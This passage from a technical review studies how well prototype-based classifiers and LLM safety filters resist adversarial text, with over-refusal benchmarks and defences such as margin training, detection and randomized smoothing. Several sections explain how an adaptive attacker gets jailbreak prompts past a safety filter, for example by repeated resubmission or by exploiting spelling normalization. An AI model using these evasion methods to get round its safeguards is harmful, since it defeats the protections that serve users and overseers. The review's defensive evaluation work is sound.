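F1 combines missed unsafe prompts and refused safe ones into one score, but with so few prompts we can sometimes work out each count. MLPM's F1 of 97.44 on Llama is only possible if it missed seven unsafe prompts and refused three safe ones, a false refusal rate of 1.2%. Arbiter refused 12 of the 250 safe prompts, or 4.8%. WildGuard's score fits two very different results, and the difference would matter to a developer choosing a filter. It could have missed 16 unsafe prompts and refused two safe ones, or missed six and refused 13.

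The prototype filter did well here, but the difference between 1.2% and 4.8% is only nine prompts. MLPM scored much lower on XSTest after training on Aegis, which shows that the result also depends on the training examples.

OR-Bench is a much larger collection of alarming but supposedly harmless prompts, written and filtered by language models. Some of the prompts are in fact harmful, and a filter that correctly refuses them gets a worse score. *DDOR* (2026) checked 300 OR-Bench prompts, half from the difficult "safe" set and half from the toxic set, and found that OR-Bench's filtering method accepted 28.28% of the harmful ones as safe. The published percentages fit 198 harmful prompts and 102 harmless ones. Since only 150 came from the toxic set, at least 48 of the 150 supposedly safe prompts must have counted as harmful.

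XSTest and OR-Bench may also measure different things. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared models' scores on each with their scores on a newly generated set of harmless borderline questions. OR-Bench scores agreed closely with scores on the new set, while XSTest scores had a weak negative correlation with them. *SSP-Bench* also found that models that refused harmful prompts more often tended to refuse harmless ones more often. These results concern chatbots' own refusals, so they apply only indirectly to filters.

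Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that this trade-off is unavoidable. They tested filters on PHTest, a collection of "pseudo-harmful" prompts that look dangerous but are not, and on sets of attacks including WildJailbreak. Their clearest evidence comes from using general-purpose language models as filters, with either simple or detailed instructions. The table shows F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

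| Model | PHTest, simple | PHTest, detailed | WildJailbreak, simple | WildJailbreak, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.975 | 0.962 | 0.819 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.778 | 0.862 |
| Mistral Large | 0.951 | 0.882 | 0.782 | 0.929 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.906 | 0.927 |

Detailed instructions made all four models better at detecting attacks but worse on PHTest, though the size of the decline varied a lot. If every PHTest prompt is harmless, Mistral's false refusal rate rose from about 9% to 21%, while Gemini's rose from about 7% to 8%.

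This supports a trade-off between the two errors within each model, but a better filter can reduce both. With simple instructions, GPT-4o scored higher than Mistral on both collections. A filter can also get a perfect score on one collection by blocking almost nothing. Microsoft's Azure filter scored 1.000 on PHTest but only 0.162 on WildJailbreak. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells some of the filters they tested, but none of those discussed here.

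The false refusal rate also depends heavily on which safe texts a tester chooses. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and responses, and found that the ShieldGemma models refused safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. But when Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested ShieldGemma 9B on seven collections of ordinary prompts, including maths problems and programming tasks, it accepted every prompt. Those collections contain few borderline prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how the model behaves near the boundary.

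### Known jailbreaks and attackers who search

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot that would normally refuse. WildJailbreak's test set contains 2,000 jailbreaks and 210 harmless prompts with similarly elaborate wording.

F1 is a poor measure with so few harmless prompts, because a filter that flagged everything would score 95.0. MLPM scored above that on OLMo 2 (97.55) but below it on Llama (94.69), Mistral (93.65) and Qwen3 (92.00).

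Separate error rates for harmful and harmless prompts are more useful than F1. In the Arbiter paper, another guard, AprielGuard, had a high F1 of 96 but refused 31% of the harmless prompts. Arbiter refused 7.62% of the harmless prompts and missed 3.85% of the harmful ones. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduces LR-Guard, which replaces Arbiter's written reasoning with internal vectors. LR-Guard missed slightly fewer harmful prompts than Arbiter (3.30%) but refused three more harmless ones (9.05%).

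A low error rate on WildJailbreak shows only that a filter handles prompts that existed before the test. The people who wrote known jailbreaks were mostly trying to fool a chatbot and had no reason to move an embedding to the safe side of a particular filter's boundary. Their elaborate wording may even make the prompts easier to recognize. An attacker targeting the filter instead revises each prompt based on whether the filter accepted the previous one.

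Suppose a filter catches 98% of harmful prompts, and each new version of a request has an independent 2% chance of passing. After 100 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 87%. Real versions are not independent, and some would no longer ask for the harmful thing, so the figure could be lower. But an attacker who learns from each response can do better than one who guesses blindly. In tests by Sourati and colleagues, edits made against other models fooled an ordinary classifier far less often than edits found by searching against it directly.

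A high score can also mean that the test resembles the training examples. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested MLPM on HarmBench, a collection of 239 harmful prompts. With Mistral as the language model, the F1 corresponds to four missed prompts when the training examples came from WildGuardMix and 92 when they came from Aegis. The test prompts and language model were the same, so the difference came from the examples used to form the prototypes and train the layer weights. The same concern applies to WildJailbreak, because many of its creators also built WildGuardMix.

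Scores vary just as much between collections of attacks. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, Llama Guard's F1 was 0.897 on one collection and 0.494 on another made up of very long prompts. Since a filter's score on one fixed collection can be such a poor guide to its score on another, it is weak evidence of how the filter would perform against an attacker who chooses prompts because they get past it.

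The published evaluation of MLPM uses fixed collections of text. It doesn't measure how labels change after typos or rewording, and it doesn't include a search for text that evades the filter. The Reflex-Guard evaluation also uses prepared prompts. Other teams may have run such a search on their own prototype filters, but it is unknown how well these two would resist a determined attacker.

Unlike a filter with a separate encoder, MLPM uses the chatbot's own hidden states. If a search finds an edit that moves those states to the safe side, the edit also changes the information the chatbot uses to produce its answer. The edit might therefore make the answer harmless, in which case accepting the prompt would do no damage. To find out, a tester would have to let the chatbot answer each accepted prompt in a closed environment and have people judge the answers.

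## Training for wider margins and steadier embeddings

A developer can train a classifier to withstand small edits by placing the prototypes so that texts lie farther from the boundary, or by teaching the encoder to move embeddings less when an edit doesn't change the meaning. Most tests of the first approach used images, while researchers have also tested the second on text.

### The GLVQ loss

GLVQ, Sato and Yamada's version of learning vector quantization, trains prototypes by minimizing a loss that contains the hypothesis margin. For a labelled example, let a be the distance to the nearest prototype of the right class and b the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The loss is

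$$g\left(\frac{a-b}{a+b}\right).$$

- The numerator, a − b, is negative when the label is right. It is then minus twice the hypothesis margin, so lowering it widens the margin.
- The denominator, a + b, keeps the fraction between −1 and 1. Saralajew and colleagues note that training can become unstable without it. It also makes the fraction independent of scale, so an encoder trained with this loss can't lower it by multiplying every embedding by ten.
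- The activation function g increases with the fraction and controls how strongly each example influences training.

Many programs use squared distances for a and b. The numerator then has the same sign, and lowering it still favours a wider margin.

One training step on the help desk's borderline refund message at (0.52, 0.50) moves both prototypes. The message's squared distances are 0.168 to billing and 0.192 to delivery, so the fraction is −0.067. With g(u) = u and a learning rate of 0.01, the billing prototype moves 5.9% of the way toward the message, to (0.783, 0.218). The delivery prototype moves away from the message by 5.2% of the distance between them, to (0.183, 0.816).

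The message's hypothesis margin grows from 0.014 to 0.038. The misspelled version at (0.48, 0.51), which the classifier had labelled delivery, is now 0.421 from billing and 0.426 from delivery. The classifier now correctly labels it billing, although the training step didn't use the misspelled version.

The same step moves the boundary closer to some delivery messages. Training repeats the step for every example, so the prototypes settle where the pulls and pushes balance. The average loss falls, but some texts can end up with narrower margins than before.

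The activation function affects how much each text influences training. A common choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−βu)), where u is the fraction and β sets the steepness. For the clear billing message at (0.7, 0.4), u is −0.783. With β = 1, the sigmoid is nearly as steep there as at the borderline message, so both messages influence training about equally. With β = 10, it is more than 500 times steeper at the borderline message, so training concentrates on texts near the boundary.

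In *Activation Functions for Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, Villmann, Ravichandran and colleagues (2019) compared activation functions on four small datasets of spectra and medical records. A sigmoid with β = 1 was about as accurate as no activation function, and a sigmoid with a tuned β was roughly 24% more accurate than either. They measured accuracy and training speed but not robustness.

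A simpler loss aims at one chosen radius ε:

$$\max(0,\ a-b+2\varepsilon).$$

The simpler loss stops rewarding a wider margin once a text's margin reaches ε. With ε = 0.05, the clear billing message has a loss of zero, and the borderline message has a loss of 0.07. When Saralajew and colleagues tried both losses on images of digits, the GLVQ loss often gave the better guarantee, even at the radius for which they had tuned the simpler loss. They also advise against stopping training when accuracy levels off, because the margins can keep growing after that.

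### Cross-entropy, clustering and separation

Prototypical networks, the class-mean classifiers of Snell and colleagues, turn squared distances into probabilities and minimize cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the right class's probability. With two prototypes a distance D apart and a text at distance m from the boundary, this loss is

$$\ln\left(1+e^{-2Dm}\right).$$

Cross-entropy falls when m grows, but it also falls when D grows and the boundary stays where it is. Suppose the help desk moves its prototypes outward along the line between them, billing to (1.4, −0.4) and delivery to (−0.4, 1.4). The boundary doesn't move, and the clear billing message is still 0.212 from it, but the message's cross-entropy falls from 0.53 to 0.29. The GLVQ fraction, calculated with squared distances, rises from −0.78 to −0.32, so the GLVQ loss penalizes the same change.

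Saralajew and colleagues compared GLVQ with a prototype classifier trained with cross-entropy. They attacked both with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps along the gradient while keeping every pixel change within a limit. The table shows error rates as percentages, and pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Images and limit per pixel | Loss | Original images | Under attack | Certified maximum |
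|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | GLVQ | 3.66 | 16.39 | 20.58 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Cross-entropy | 1.70 | 100.00 | none |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | GLVQ | 59.35 | 79.54 | 79.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Cross-entropy | 54.71 | 99.04 | none |

Cross-entropy gave better accuracy on the original images but almost no robustness. The loss may not be the only reason, because the formula printed for the cross-entropy classifier uses Euclidean distance, whereas GLVQ used the largest change in any pixel, the same measure that limited the attack. Both classifiers also compared raw pixels, so the result doesn't show that a text encoder trained with cross-entropy would be as fragile.

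Other losses treat the two distances separately. A clustering loss pulls each embedding toward a prototype of its own class, which reduces a. A separation loss either pushes the embedding away from the other prototypes, which increases b, or pushes the prototypes apart. Neither loss measures the margin. For example, a text with a = 0.20 and b = 0.25 has a lower clustering loss than one with a = 0.40 and b = 0.90, but its margin is only a tenth as wide.

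Training that targets the margin itself serves both aims. *Learning Towards the Largest Margins* (2022) proves that maximizing the smallest margin in a dataset also gives the best separation between the prototypes. Pursuing only one aim can make a classifier less robust. In tests by Sourati and colleagues, stronger clustering made attacks on text classifiers more successful.

### Lipschitz training

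A wide margin protects the input only if the encoder stretches distances by no more than a limited factor, L. Khan and colleagues therefore train the encoder to respect such a limit, in two stages:

1. Take a training image x and add random noise to every pixel to get a neighbour y.
2. Measure how far apart the two embeddings are. If the distance is more than L times the distance between the images, add a penalty.
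3. Train the encoder and an ordinary linear layer to classify the images while keeping the penalties small, with fresh noise for every batch.
4. Freeze the encoder and fit one prototype per class with the GLVQ loss.

For one pair of images, the penalty is

$$\max\left(0,\ \|f(x)-f(y)\|^2-L^2\|x-y\|^2\right),$$

where f is the encoder. On MNIST, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 784 pixels, so y is typically about 2.8 from x. With L = 0.032, the embedding may move 0.09 without a penalty. If it moves 0.15, the penalty is 0.014, which training multiplies by a weight of 10 before adding it to the classification loss.

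An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would never incur a penalty, but it couldn't classify anything. The classification loss prevents this by keeping the classes apart. The weight controls the balance between the penalty and the classification loss.

The prototypes start as randomly chosen training images. Fitting changes their pixels, and the frozen encoder maps the changed images to vectors, so each prototype remains a viewable image. Only this second stage uses the GLVQ loss, so the encoder was trained to stretch distances less and to suit a linear layer, but not to widen the margins of these prototypes.

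The method takes little compute because it needs only one extra pass through the encoder per batch. Adversarial training, the standard alternative, runs an attack on every training example and needs several passes for each. However, random noise rarely points in the direction that the encoder stretches most.

Khalid and Paaßen used a similar penalty with L = 1 in their earlier paper and reported that it made prototypes more robust on all three image collections. Khan and colleagues later found that values of L above about 0.7 had almost no effect, because ordinary training already kept the stretching below that. The early experiments in which they attacked the wrong loss also used L = 1. If those experiments were the ones in the earlier paper, the weakened attack could explain the reported gains.

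### What Lipschitz training achieved on images

Khan and colleagues compared three classifiers (a linear layer, a support vector machine and GLVQ prototypes), each on an ordinary encoder and on a Lipschitz-trained one. The clearest benefit was on MNIST. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.20, prototypes on the Lipschitz-trained encoder labelled about 53% of images correctly, while every classifier on the ordinary encoder scored near zero. Against a weaker, single-step attack, the same prototypes were about 81% accurate at 0.20 and 43% at 0.40.

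Another test searched for the smallest change that would alter each label. On MNIST, Lipschitz training raised the average size of this change from 1.57 to 2.93 for the prototype classifier and from 0.91 to 1.79 for the other two classifiers.

The results on photographs were much weaker. On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz-trained prototypes did best under PGD, but the smallest label-changing edit averaged 0.194 with or without Lipschitz training. On Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs, the average rose from 0.387 without Lipschitz training to 0.414 with it. That gain is too small to trust, because the averages for classifiers without Lipschitz training shifted by 0.08 to 0.10 between two runs of the same test. The support vector machine did better than the prototypes under PGD on Imagenette.

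Lipschitz training also reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs, as the next table shows in percentages.

| Classifier | Encoder | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Ordinary | 98.24 | 78.97 | 73.20 |
| Linear layer | Lipschitz-trained | 98.36 | 76.31 | 65.19 |
| Prototypes | Ordinary | 97.82 | 79.18 | 76.40 |
| Prototypes | Lipschitz-trained | 98.09 | 76.49 | 67.19 |

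The linear layer lost 2.66 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.01 on Imagenette, and the prototypes lost slightly more. Part of the loss on Imagenette may come from stopping too early, because all the encoders had 50 passes through the training data and the constrained one learned more slowly.

The encoders also often exceeded the limit they were trained to stay within. For each penalty weight, the table shows the share of sampled pairs that exceeded L = 0.032, followed by accuracy on unaltered images. The accuracies at a weight of 10 differ slightly from those above.

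| Weight | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% exceeded, 98.5% accurate | 100% exceeded, 78.1% accurate | 98% exceeded, 76.4% accurate |
| 10 | 25% exceeded, 98.3% accurate | 95% exceeded, 75.5% accurate | 55% exceeded, 66.5% accurate |
| 100 | 4% exceeded, 98.1% accurate | 40% exceeded, 67.0% accurate | 13% exceeded, 30.7% accurate |

At the weight of 10 used in the main tests, a quarter of the MNIST pairs and nearly all the CIFAR-10 pairs exceeded the limit, so the method certifies nothing. Raising the weight brings the encoder closer to meeting the limit, but on Imagenette the encoder then loses most of its accuracy.

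These measurements may also explain why the gain on CIFAR-10 was so small. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 cut the average stretch from 0.200 to 0.081. If the distances between classes shrank by a similar factor, attacks would need to change the pixels about as much as before. Khan and colleagues don't report how far the embeddings were from the boundary, so this explanation is untested.

### Adding prototypes to hardened image models

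Prototypes can also be added to a network already hardened by adversarial training. Wang does this for images with Hybrid Prototype Mixing, which combines two means for each class. One is a running average over the training data, and the other is an average over the images in the current batch that the network's ordinary layer assigns to that class. A small trained layer mixes the two, and each image gets the label of the nearest mixed prototype.

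Robust accuracy rose by 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points across eleven combinations of model and image dataset. The strongest CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. To save computing time, Wang used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, about 2,500, so gains of less than a point, such as two of the three on CIFAR-100, may be due to chance.

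The gain depends on more than replacing an ordinary layer with distances. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the leading model had 58.3% robust accuracy with its original layer, 55.1% with distances alone, and 60.6% with the complete method. Leaving the running averages out of the complete method reduced accuracy to 58.4%, which removed nearly all the improvement.

The batch averages would be awkward in a text filter because a text's label could depend on which other texts the filter processed at the same time. An attacker who could submit several texts together might use some of them to move the prototypes. A filter could avoid this by using only the running averages, but that would be a different method from the one Wang tested.

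### Training text encoders on edited texts

The simplest defence for text is adversarial augmentation, in which a developer attacks the classifier once, adds the edited texts it misclassified to the training data with their original labels, and trains it again. Adversarial training repeats the search for edits throughout training, so the attack adapts as the encoder changes. In tests by Sourati and colleagues, ordinary classifiers usually gained more robustness from augmentation than from prototypes.

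Both methods assume that an edited text should keep its label. If an attack turns "not open" into "now open", keeping the label trains the encoder to ignore the difference.

*Robustness in Both Domains* describes adversarial training for the text encoders of CLIP models, which match images with captions. The method, called LEAF, uses no class labels. It keeps a frozen copy f₀ of the original encoder and trains a new one, f, to minimize

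$$\sum_x \max_{x'} \|f_0(x)-f(x')\|^2,$$

where x′ is any allowed version of the text x with one changed character. Training pulls the embedding of the most damaging typo back toward the place where the original encoder put the correct text. Because the targets come from the original encoder, prototypes calculated with it would probably still work, although a developer should check this.

To find a damaging typo quickly, LEAF tries a space at each of 50 random positions in the text and keeps the position that moves the embedding furthest from its target. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. This took 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 texts, compared with 118 seconds for a more thorough search. After a short training run, robust accuracy was 59.8% with the fast search and 60.2% with the thorough one.

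The test task was to sort AG News articles by topic without training on labelled articles. CLIP models usually do such tasks by choosing the class whose embedding is most similar to the input's, much like a nearest-anchor classifier. When an attacker could change one character, accuracy was 44.5% with the original encoder and 63.3% after LEAF training. The trained encoder was also more accurate than the original when two to five characters were changed, although training had used only one-character changes.

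A variant that made one random change instead of searching for a harmful one improved robust accuracy by 9.9 points, compared with 18.7 for the full search. This variant is similar to Lipschitz training with L = 0, but uses a random typo in place of random pixel noise. Random edits, which take little compute, can therefore help a text encoder, but searching for harmful ones nearly doubled the gain here.

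The CLIP model's accuracy at recognizing unaltered photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5% when training allowed any change of character, but it fell much less when the search excluded edits that create a new English word. That rule excludes changing "now" to "not", but also harmless changes that produce a real word. The AG News attack did not follow the rule, so some of its edits may have changed the text's meaning.

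LEAF trains only against character changes, so its results are little evidence of robustness to synonyms or paraphrases. It also does not fully protect against typos. In the short training runs, accuracy fell from about 77% on unedited articles to about 60% when an attack changed a single character.

### Pulling paraphrases together and pushing opposites apart

An encoder should keep a text's embedding steady under a harmless edit but move it when the meaning changes. Contrastive training works on both at once. Each training example has an anchor text (here simply the starting text, not a prototype), a positive text with a similar meaning and one or more negative texts with different meanings. If s⁺ is the anchor's cosine similarity to the positive and s⁻ its similarity to one negative, a common loss is

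$$\ln\left(1+e^{s^- - s^+}\right).$$

The training loss falls as the anchor moves closer to the positive than to the negative. A hard negative differs from the anchor by only a word or two, so the encoder has to use those words to distinguish them.

In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) built such examples from 31,000 sentences. A language model wrote four negated versions of each sentence to serve as negatives, for example by adding "not" or replacing a word with its opposite. The positives were two hedged versions with words such as "probably". The researchers trained MPNet, a widely used sentence encoder, on these examples and called the result HedgeMPNet.

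One of their examples is "Global warming is real". MPNet gave it a cosine similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and only 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real", so the contradicting sentence was closer than the agreeing one. After training, the similarities were 0.39 and 0.85. For embeddings of length one, the distance to the contradicting sentence grew from 0.62 to 1.10.

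The next table shows the average benchmark scores. Higher is better.

| Test | MPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, four benchmarks | 32.13 | 54.17 |
| General tasks, 56 datasets | 58.79 | 57.14 |
| Classification | 65.07 | 69.74 |
| Clustering | 43.69 | 36.88 |
| Retrieval | 43.10 | 35.75 |
| Sentence similarity | 80.28 | 77.49 |

The general average fell only slightly, but scores for some kinds of task changed much more. Classification improved, especially for sentiment, where words like "not" often decide the label. Clustering and retrieval each lost about seven points. The loss in clustering matters for sorting messages by subject, because class means work best when texts on the same subject lie close together.

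More training data improved the negation scores but reduced general performance further. Truong and colleagues judged about 150,000 examples the best compromise. The negated sentences produced most of the gain on negation, and the hedged ones helped preserve general performance.

However, hedging changes a sentence's meaning. "I will probably go to school" is less certain than "I will go to school", so HedgeMPNet learned to place slightly different claims close together. Because the benchmarks contain no attacks, they also don't test whether its embeddings are steadier under typos or synonym replacements, or how many texts would change label in a prototype classifier.

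Generating hard negatives automatically has its own risks. *Domain Adaptation for Japanese Sentence Embeddings with Contrastive Learning* (2025) creates them by replacing noun phrases. In help-desk messages, replacing "refund" with "parcel" gives a useful negative, but replacing "parcel" with "package" would teach the encoder to separate two messages with the same meaning. *Span Modeling for Idiomaticity and Figurative Language Detection with Span Contrastive Loss* (2026) warns of such false negatives and adds that hard negatives can make training unstable.

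Contrastive training conflicts with a Lipschitz limit based on the number of edits, because it moves texts such as "now open" and "not open" far apart even though they differ by only one letter. Combining the two would require a limit that covers only edits that preserve meaning, and a reliable way to recognize those edits.

### Applying the image methods to text

The experiments with Lipschitz training and Hybrid Prototype Mixing used only images, and Khan and colleagues suggest trying other kinds of data in future work. Text classifiers have their own defences. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on certified robustness to word substitution, cites adversarial training against synonym attacks, word recognition that tolerates misspellings and several certified methods. The text studies described here test prototypes or a more robust encoder, but none tests GLVQ prototypes on an encoder trained to resist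 edits.

A text version of Lipschitz training would replace the pixel noise with a random typo or a checked synonym. With two prototypes, it could penalize only the embedding's movement along the line between them. To keep the label of the help desk's misspelled refund message, training would have to cut that movement by more than 60% or move the boundary farther away.

The penalty should apply only to edits that leave the request unchanged. A fair test would therefore use texts that people have checked, and count both labels that change after a harmless edit and labels that stay the same after the request changes.

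## Checks and guarantees when the classifier is running

Even after careful training, some texts lie near the boundary. A developer can add defences at run time. These range from tidying the text, which helps only with edits the program recognizes, to voting schemes with a mathematical guarantee.

### Cleaning up the text

Text normalization rewrites each input in a standard form before it reaches the encoder. A normalizer might lowercase the text, delete invisible characters, replace look-alike symbols and correct spelling. It would turn "lEaves" into "leaves" and "Res©ue" into "rescue", undoing two of the edits that Sourati and colleagues reported.

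When normalization removes an edit completely, the edited text has the same embedding as the original, so its label cannot change, however close the text is to the boundary. For example, "leaves" can be written in 64 combinations of uppercase and lowercase letters, and a classifier that converts text to lowercase treats them all alike. The character-level classifiers in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) convert their input to lowercase.

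Spelling correction is less reliable because the program has to guess the intended word. The help desk customer's "xpress" is one added letter away from "express" and one deleted letter away from "press". "Payed" is a real word, used for letting out rope, so a corrector may leave it unchanged. An attacker can look for misspellings that the corrector turns into the wrong word. Normalization also doesn't handle synonyms or typos that produce another real word, such as "now" for "not".

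Normalization can create a new weakness in a safety filter if the filter checks the corrected text but the chatbot answers the original. For example, a corrector could change an unfamiliar drug name into a harmless word, and the filter would then accept a prompt that the chatbot still understands. Sending the corrected text to both avoids this mismatch, but it damages code, names and anything else that only looks like a mistake.

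### Passing borderline texts on

A classifier can also abstain when a text is too close to the boundary and send it to a stronger model or a person. With a cut-off of 0.03, the help desk would forward the borderline refund message, which is 0.014 from the boundary, as well as the misspelled version and "you invoiced me for both shipments", which are each 0.021 from the boundary on the wrong side. TextFooler's edits should often fall within the cut-off, because the attack stops as soon as the label changes.

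An attacker who knows about the band can keep editing a text until it is past the band on the other side of the boundary. The original billing message was 0.212 from the boundary, so the attacker would now have to move it 0.242, with the increase equal to the band's width on the far side. Someone could also send many borderline texts to overload the reviewers.

In a hypothetical example, a filter handles 10,000 texts, 4% of them fall in the band, and a reviewer relabels those and gets 5% wrong.

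| | Texts | Errors without review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the band | 400 | 120 | 20 |
| Outside the band | 9,600 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 200 |

The 400 reviews prevent 100 errors, or one for every four reviews. Widening the band usually prevents fewer errors per review. If the next 600 texts contain 60 errors and the reviewer's own mistakes leave 30 errors after review, the extra reviews prevent 30 errors, or one for every 20 reviews.

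The 180 errors outside the band go undetected because the distance to the boundary shows only how clearly the embedding lies on one side, and the encoder may have put it on the wrong side. If the "not" in an instruction barely changes the embedding, the text can land deep inside the wrong class. A text unlike any of the examples can also land far from the boundary, since the cells of a prototype classifier extend well beyond its examples. Confidence was also little protection against errors in the guard models that Pinneri and Louizos tested with reworded answers.

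*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) tests escalation with a safety filter for Chinese prompts, many of them about law and compliance. A fast classifier based on word frequencies labels each prompt first. If its probability for that label is below 0.70, the prompt goes to a larger model with 322 million parameters. In a live test, the fast classifier sent 7 of 130 prompts to the larger model, and the system labelled 129 correctly.

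But the fast step took about 39 milliseconds and the larger model took 22 when run alone, so sending every prompt straight to the larger model would have been quicker. Escalation saves time only if the first step is quick, as comparing an existing embedding with a few prototypes would be. Chen's filter also measures confidence by class probability, so the test is no evidence of how well a prototype's distance to the boundary identifies errors.

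The stronger model must also classify the texts it receives accurately. On a broader set of safety questions, Chen found that the fast classifier was right 53.3% of the time. The larger model was right only 56.8% of the time when trained on legal prompts alone, and 64% to 65% when also trained on general examples.

### Detecting edited texts

Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), a method by Tuck and Verma, tries to recognize adversarial texts wherever they lie. It assumes that a successful attack leaves a text's embedding unstable, so that hiding a word moves it further than usual. GPS works in four steps:

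1. Use gradients to rank the words by how strongly they influence the predicted label.
2. Hide each of the 20 top-ranked words in turn and calculate the embedding again.
3. Measure the cosine distance between each new embedding and the original.
4. Give these distances and the importance scores, in the order of the words, to a small neural network trained to separate edited texts from ordinary ones.

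Tuck and Verma tested 18 combinations of three datasets (IMDB, AG News and Yelp reviews), three attacks and two language models (RoBERTa and DeBERTa). On average, hiding a word moved adversarial texts about 1.9 times as far as ordinary ones. The ratio was almost the same when they hid random words, so the instability seems to affect the whole text, not only the words the attack changed.

Ranking the words still made detection more accurate. The table shows the percentage of texts that each detector classified correctly, averaged over the datasets and models. BERT-Attack uses a language model to suggest replacement words. TextShield and the sharpness test are earlier detectors. TextShield uses gradients, and the sharpness test measures how quickly the classifier's loss rises near a text.

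| Attack | GPS, ranked words | GPS, random words | TextShield | Sharpness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83.2 | 71.0 | 81.0 | 85.1 |
| TextFooler | 89.4 | 78.3 | 86.1 | 87.0 |
| DeepWordBug | 92.9 | 83.4 | 85.4 | 84.9 |

Tuck and Verma summarize the accuracy of GPS as over 85%. The average with gradient ranking is 88.5%, but five of the 18 results, all for BERT-Attack, are below 85%, and the lowest is 75.5%.

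Detection was also weaker against an unfamiliar attack. In Tuck and Verma's transfer tests, a detector trained on DeepWordBug's character changes had an F1 of 0.943 on that attack but 0.649 on BERT-Attack. The second score is lower than the 0.667 a detector would get by flagging every text if half of them were adversarial. Transfer between datasets worked better, with F1 scores of 0.855 and 0.878.

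Ordinary traffic probably contains a far smaller share of adversarial texts than the balanced test sets. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts are adversarial and the detector is right 88.5% of the time on both kinds. It would catch about 88 of the adversarial texts and wrongly flag about 1,140 ordinary ones. Refusing every flagged text would therefore block too many ordinary texts, but a developer could send the flagged texts to a second model.

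GPS also needs the encoder's weights to calculate gradients, so it doesn't work with many commercial encoders unless the developer ranks the words with a substitute model. Hiding 20 words takes 20 extra encoder passes per text, but hiding five keeps more than 98% of the performance that Tuck and Verma got with 50.

An attacker who knows about the test could probably pass it at least some of the time. The attacks in these experiments were designed to fool only the classifier. A new attack could also reject any edit that makes the embedding too unstable, which would take about 21 encoder passes per candidate instead of one. More simply, the attacker could make several edits that fool the classifier and submit one that passes the test. If 17% of BERT-Attack's edits pass, and each edit passes or fails independently of the others, at least one of five will pass 61% of the time.

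Published defences have a poor record against attackers who adapt. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) report in *RS-Del* that researchers defeated six of the nine defences accepted for one 2018 conference months before the conference took place. Such failures are a major reason to seek guarantees that hold against every edit up to a given size.

### Voting over shortened copies

Randomized smoothing was used earlier on noisy images, and it also works for text if the noise comes from deleting words. The classifier makes many copies of the text and deletes each word of each copy with probability p. It then labels every copy and returns the most common label.

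To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose an attacker replaces r words. With probability pʳ, a copy loses all the replaced words, and what remains is the same as it would have been for the original text. The attack can therefore change the vote share by at most 1 − pʳ. If a share s of the copies voted for the original label, that label still has at least half the votes as long as

$$s-(1-p^r)\ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

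Huang and colleagues (2023) prove that this condition covers any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements, even though the classifier itself only deletes. The certified number of edits is

$$r^*=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-s)}{\log p}\right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.9 and 95% of the votes, this gives five edits. A unanimous vote would certify six, but with p = 0.5 it would certify only one. Large guarantees therefore require deleting most of the text.

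Computing the true vote share would require classifying every possible shortened copy, so the program estimates it from a random sample. It uses one batch of copies to choose the label and a second to make a cautious, low estimate of that label's vote share. If this estimate is too low to guarantee the label, the classifier abstains. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, for example 95%, regardless of how the attacker searches.

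Short texts are very hard to protect in this way. In "I paid for express delivery, please refund the fee", suppose a copy gets the billing label only if it keeps at least one of "paid", "refund" and "fee". With p = 0.7, a copy loses all three words 34% of the time, so billing gets 66% of the votes, but certifying even one edit requires 80%. At every value of p, the vote falls at least 11 percentage points short of the required share. A long review with 30 such words would get 96% of the votes at p = 0.9, enough to certify five edits.

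Huang and colleagues tested the method on computer programs, which are much longer than messages, using a malware detector that reads bytes. They first trained the detector on shortened files, because ordinary classifiers usually perform poorly on them. On one collection, deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5% and certified predictions against a median of 137 changed bytes. On another, deleting 97% lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 92.1% and certified predictions against a median of only 22.

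*CERT-ED* (2024) describes the same method for text. On four of five datasets, it was more accurate and certified more edited texts than RanMASK, which hides words instead of deleting them. Hiding a word keeps the length of the text fixed, so RanMASK's guarantee covers replaced words but not added or deleted ones.

A fixed deletion rate suits some text lengths better than others, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate for longer texts. For example, a rule that keeps about 20 words deletes 80% of a 100-word text and 95% of a 400-word text. A unanimous vote then certifies three word replacements in the shorter text and 13 in the longer one. The proof is harder when an edit changes the length of the text, because the deletion rate changes too.

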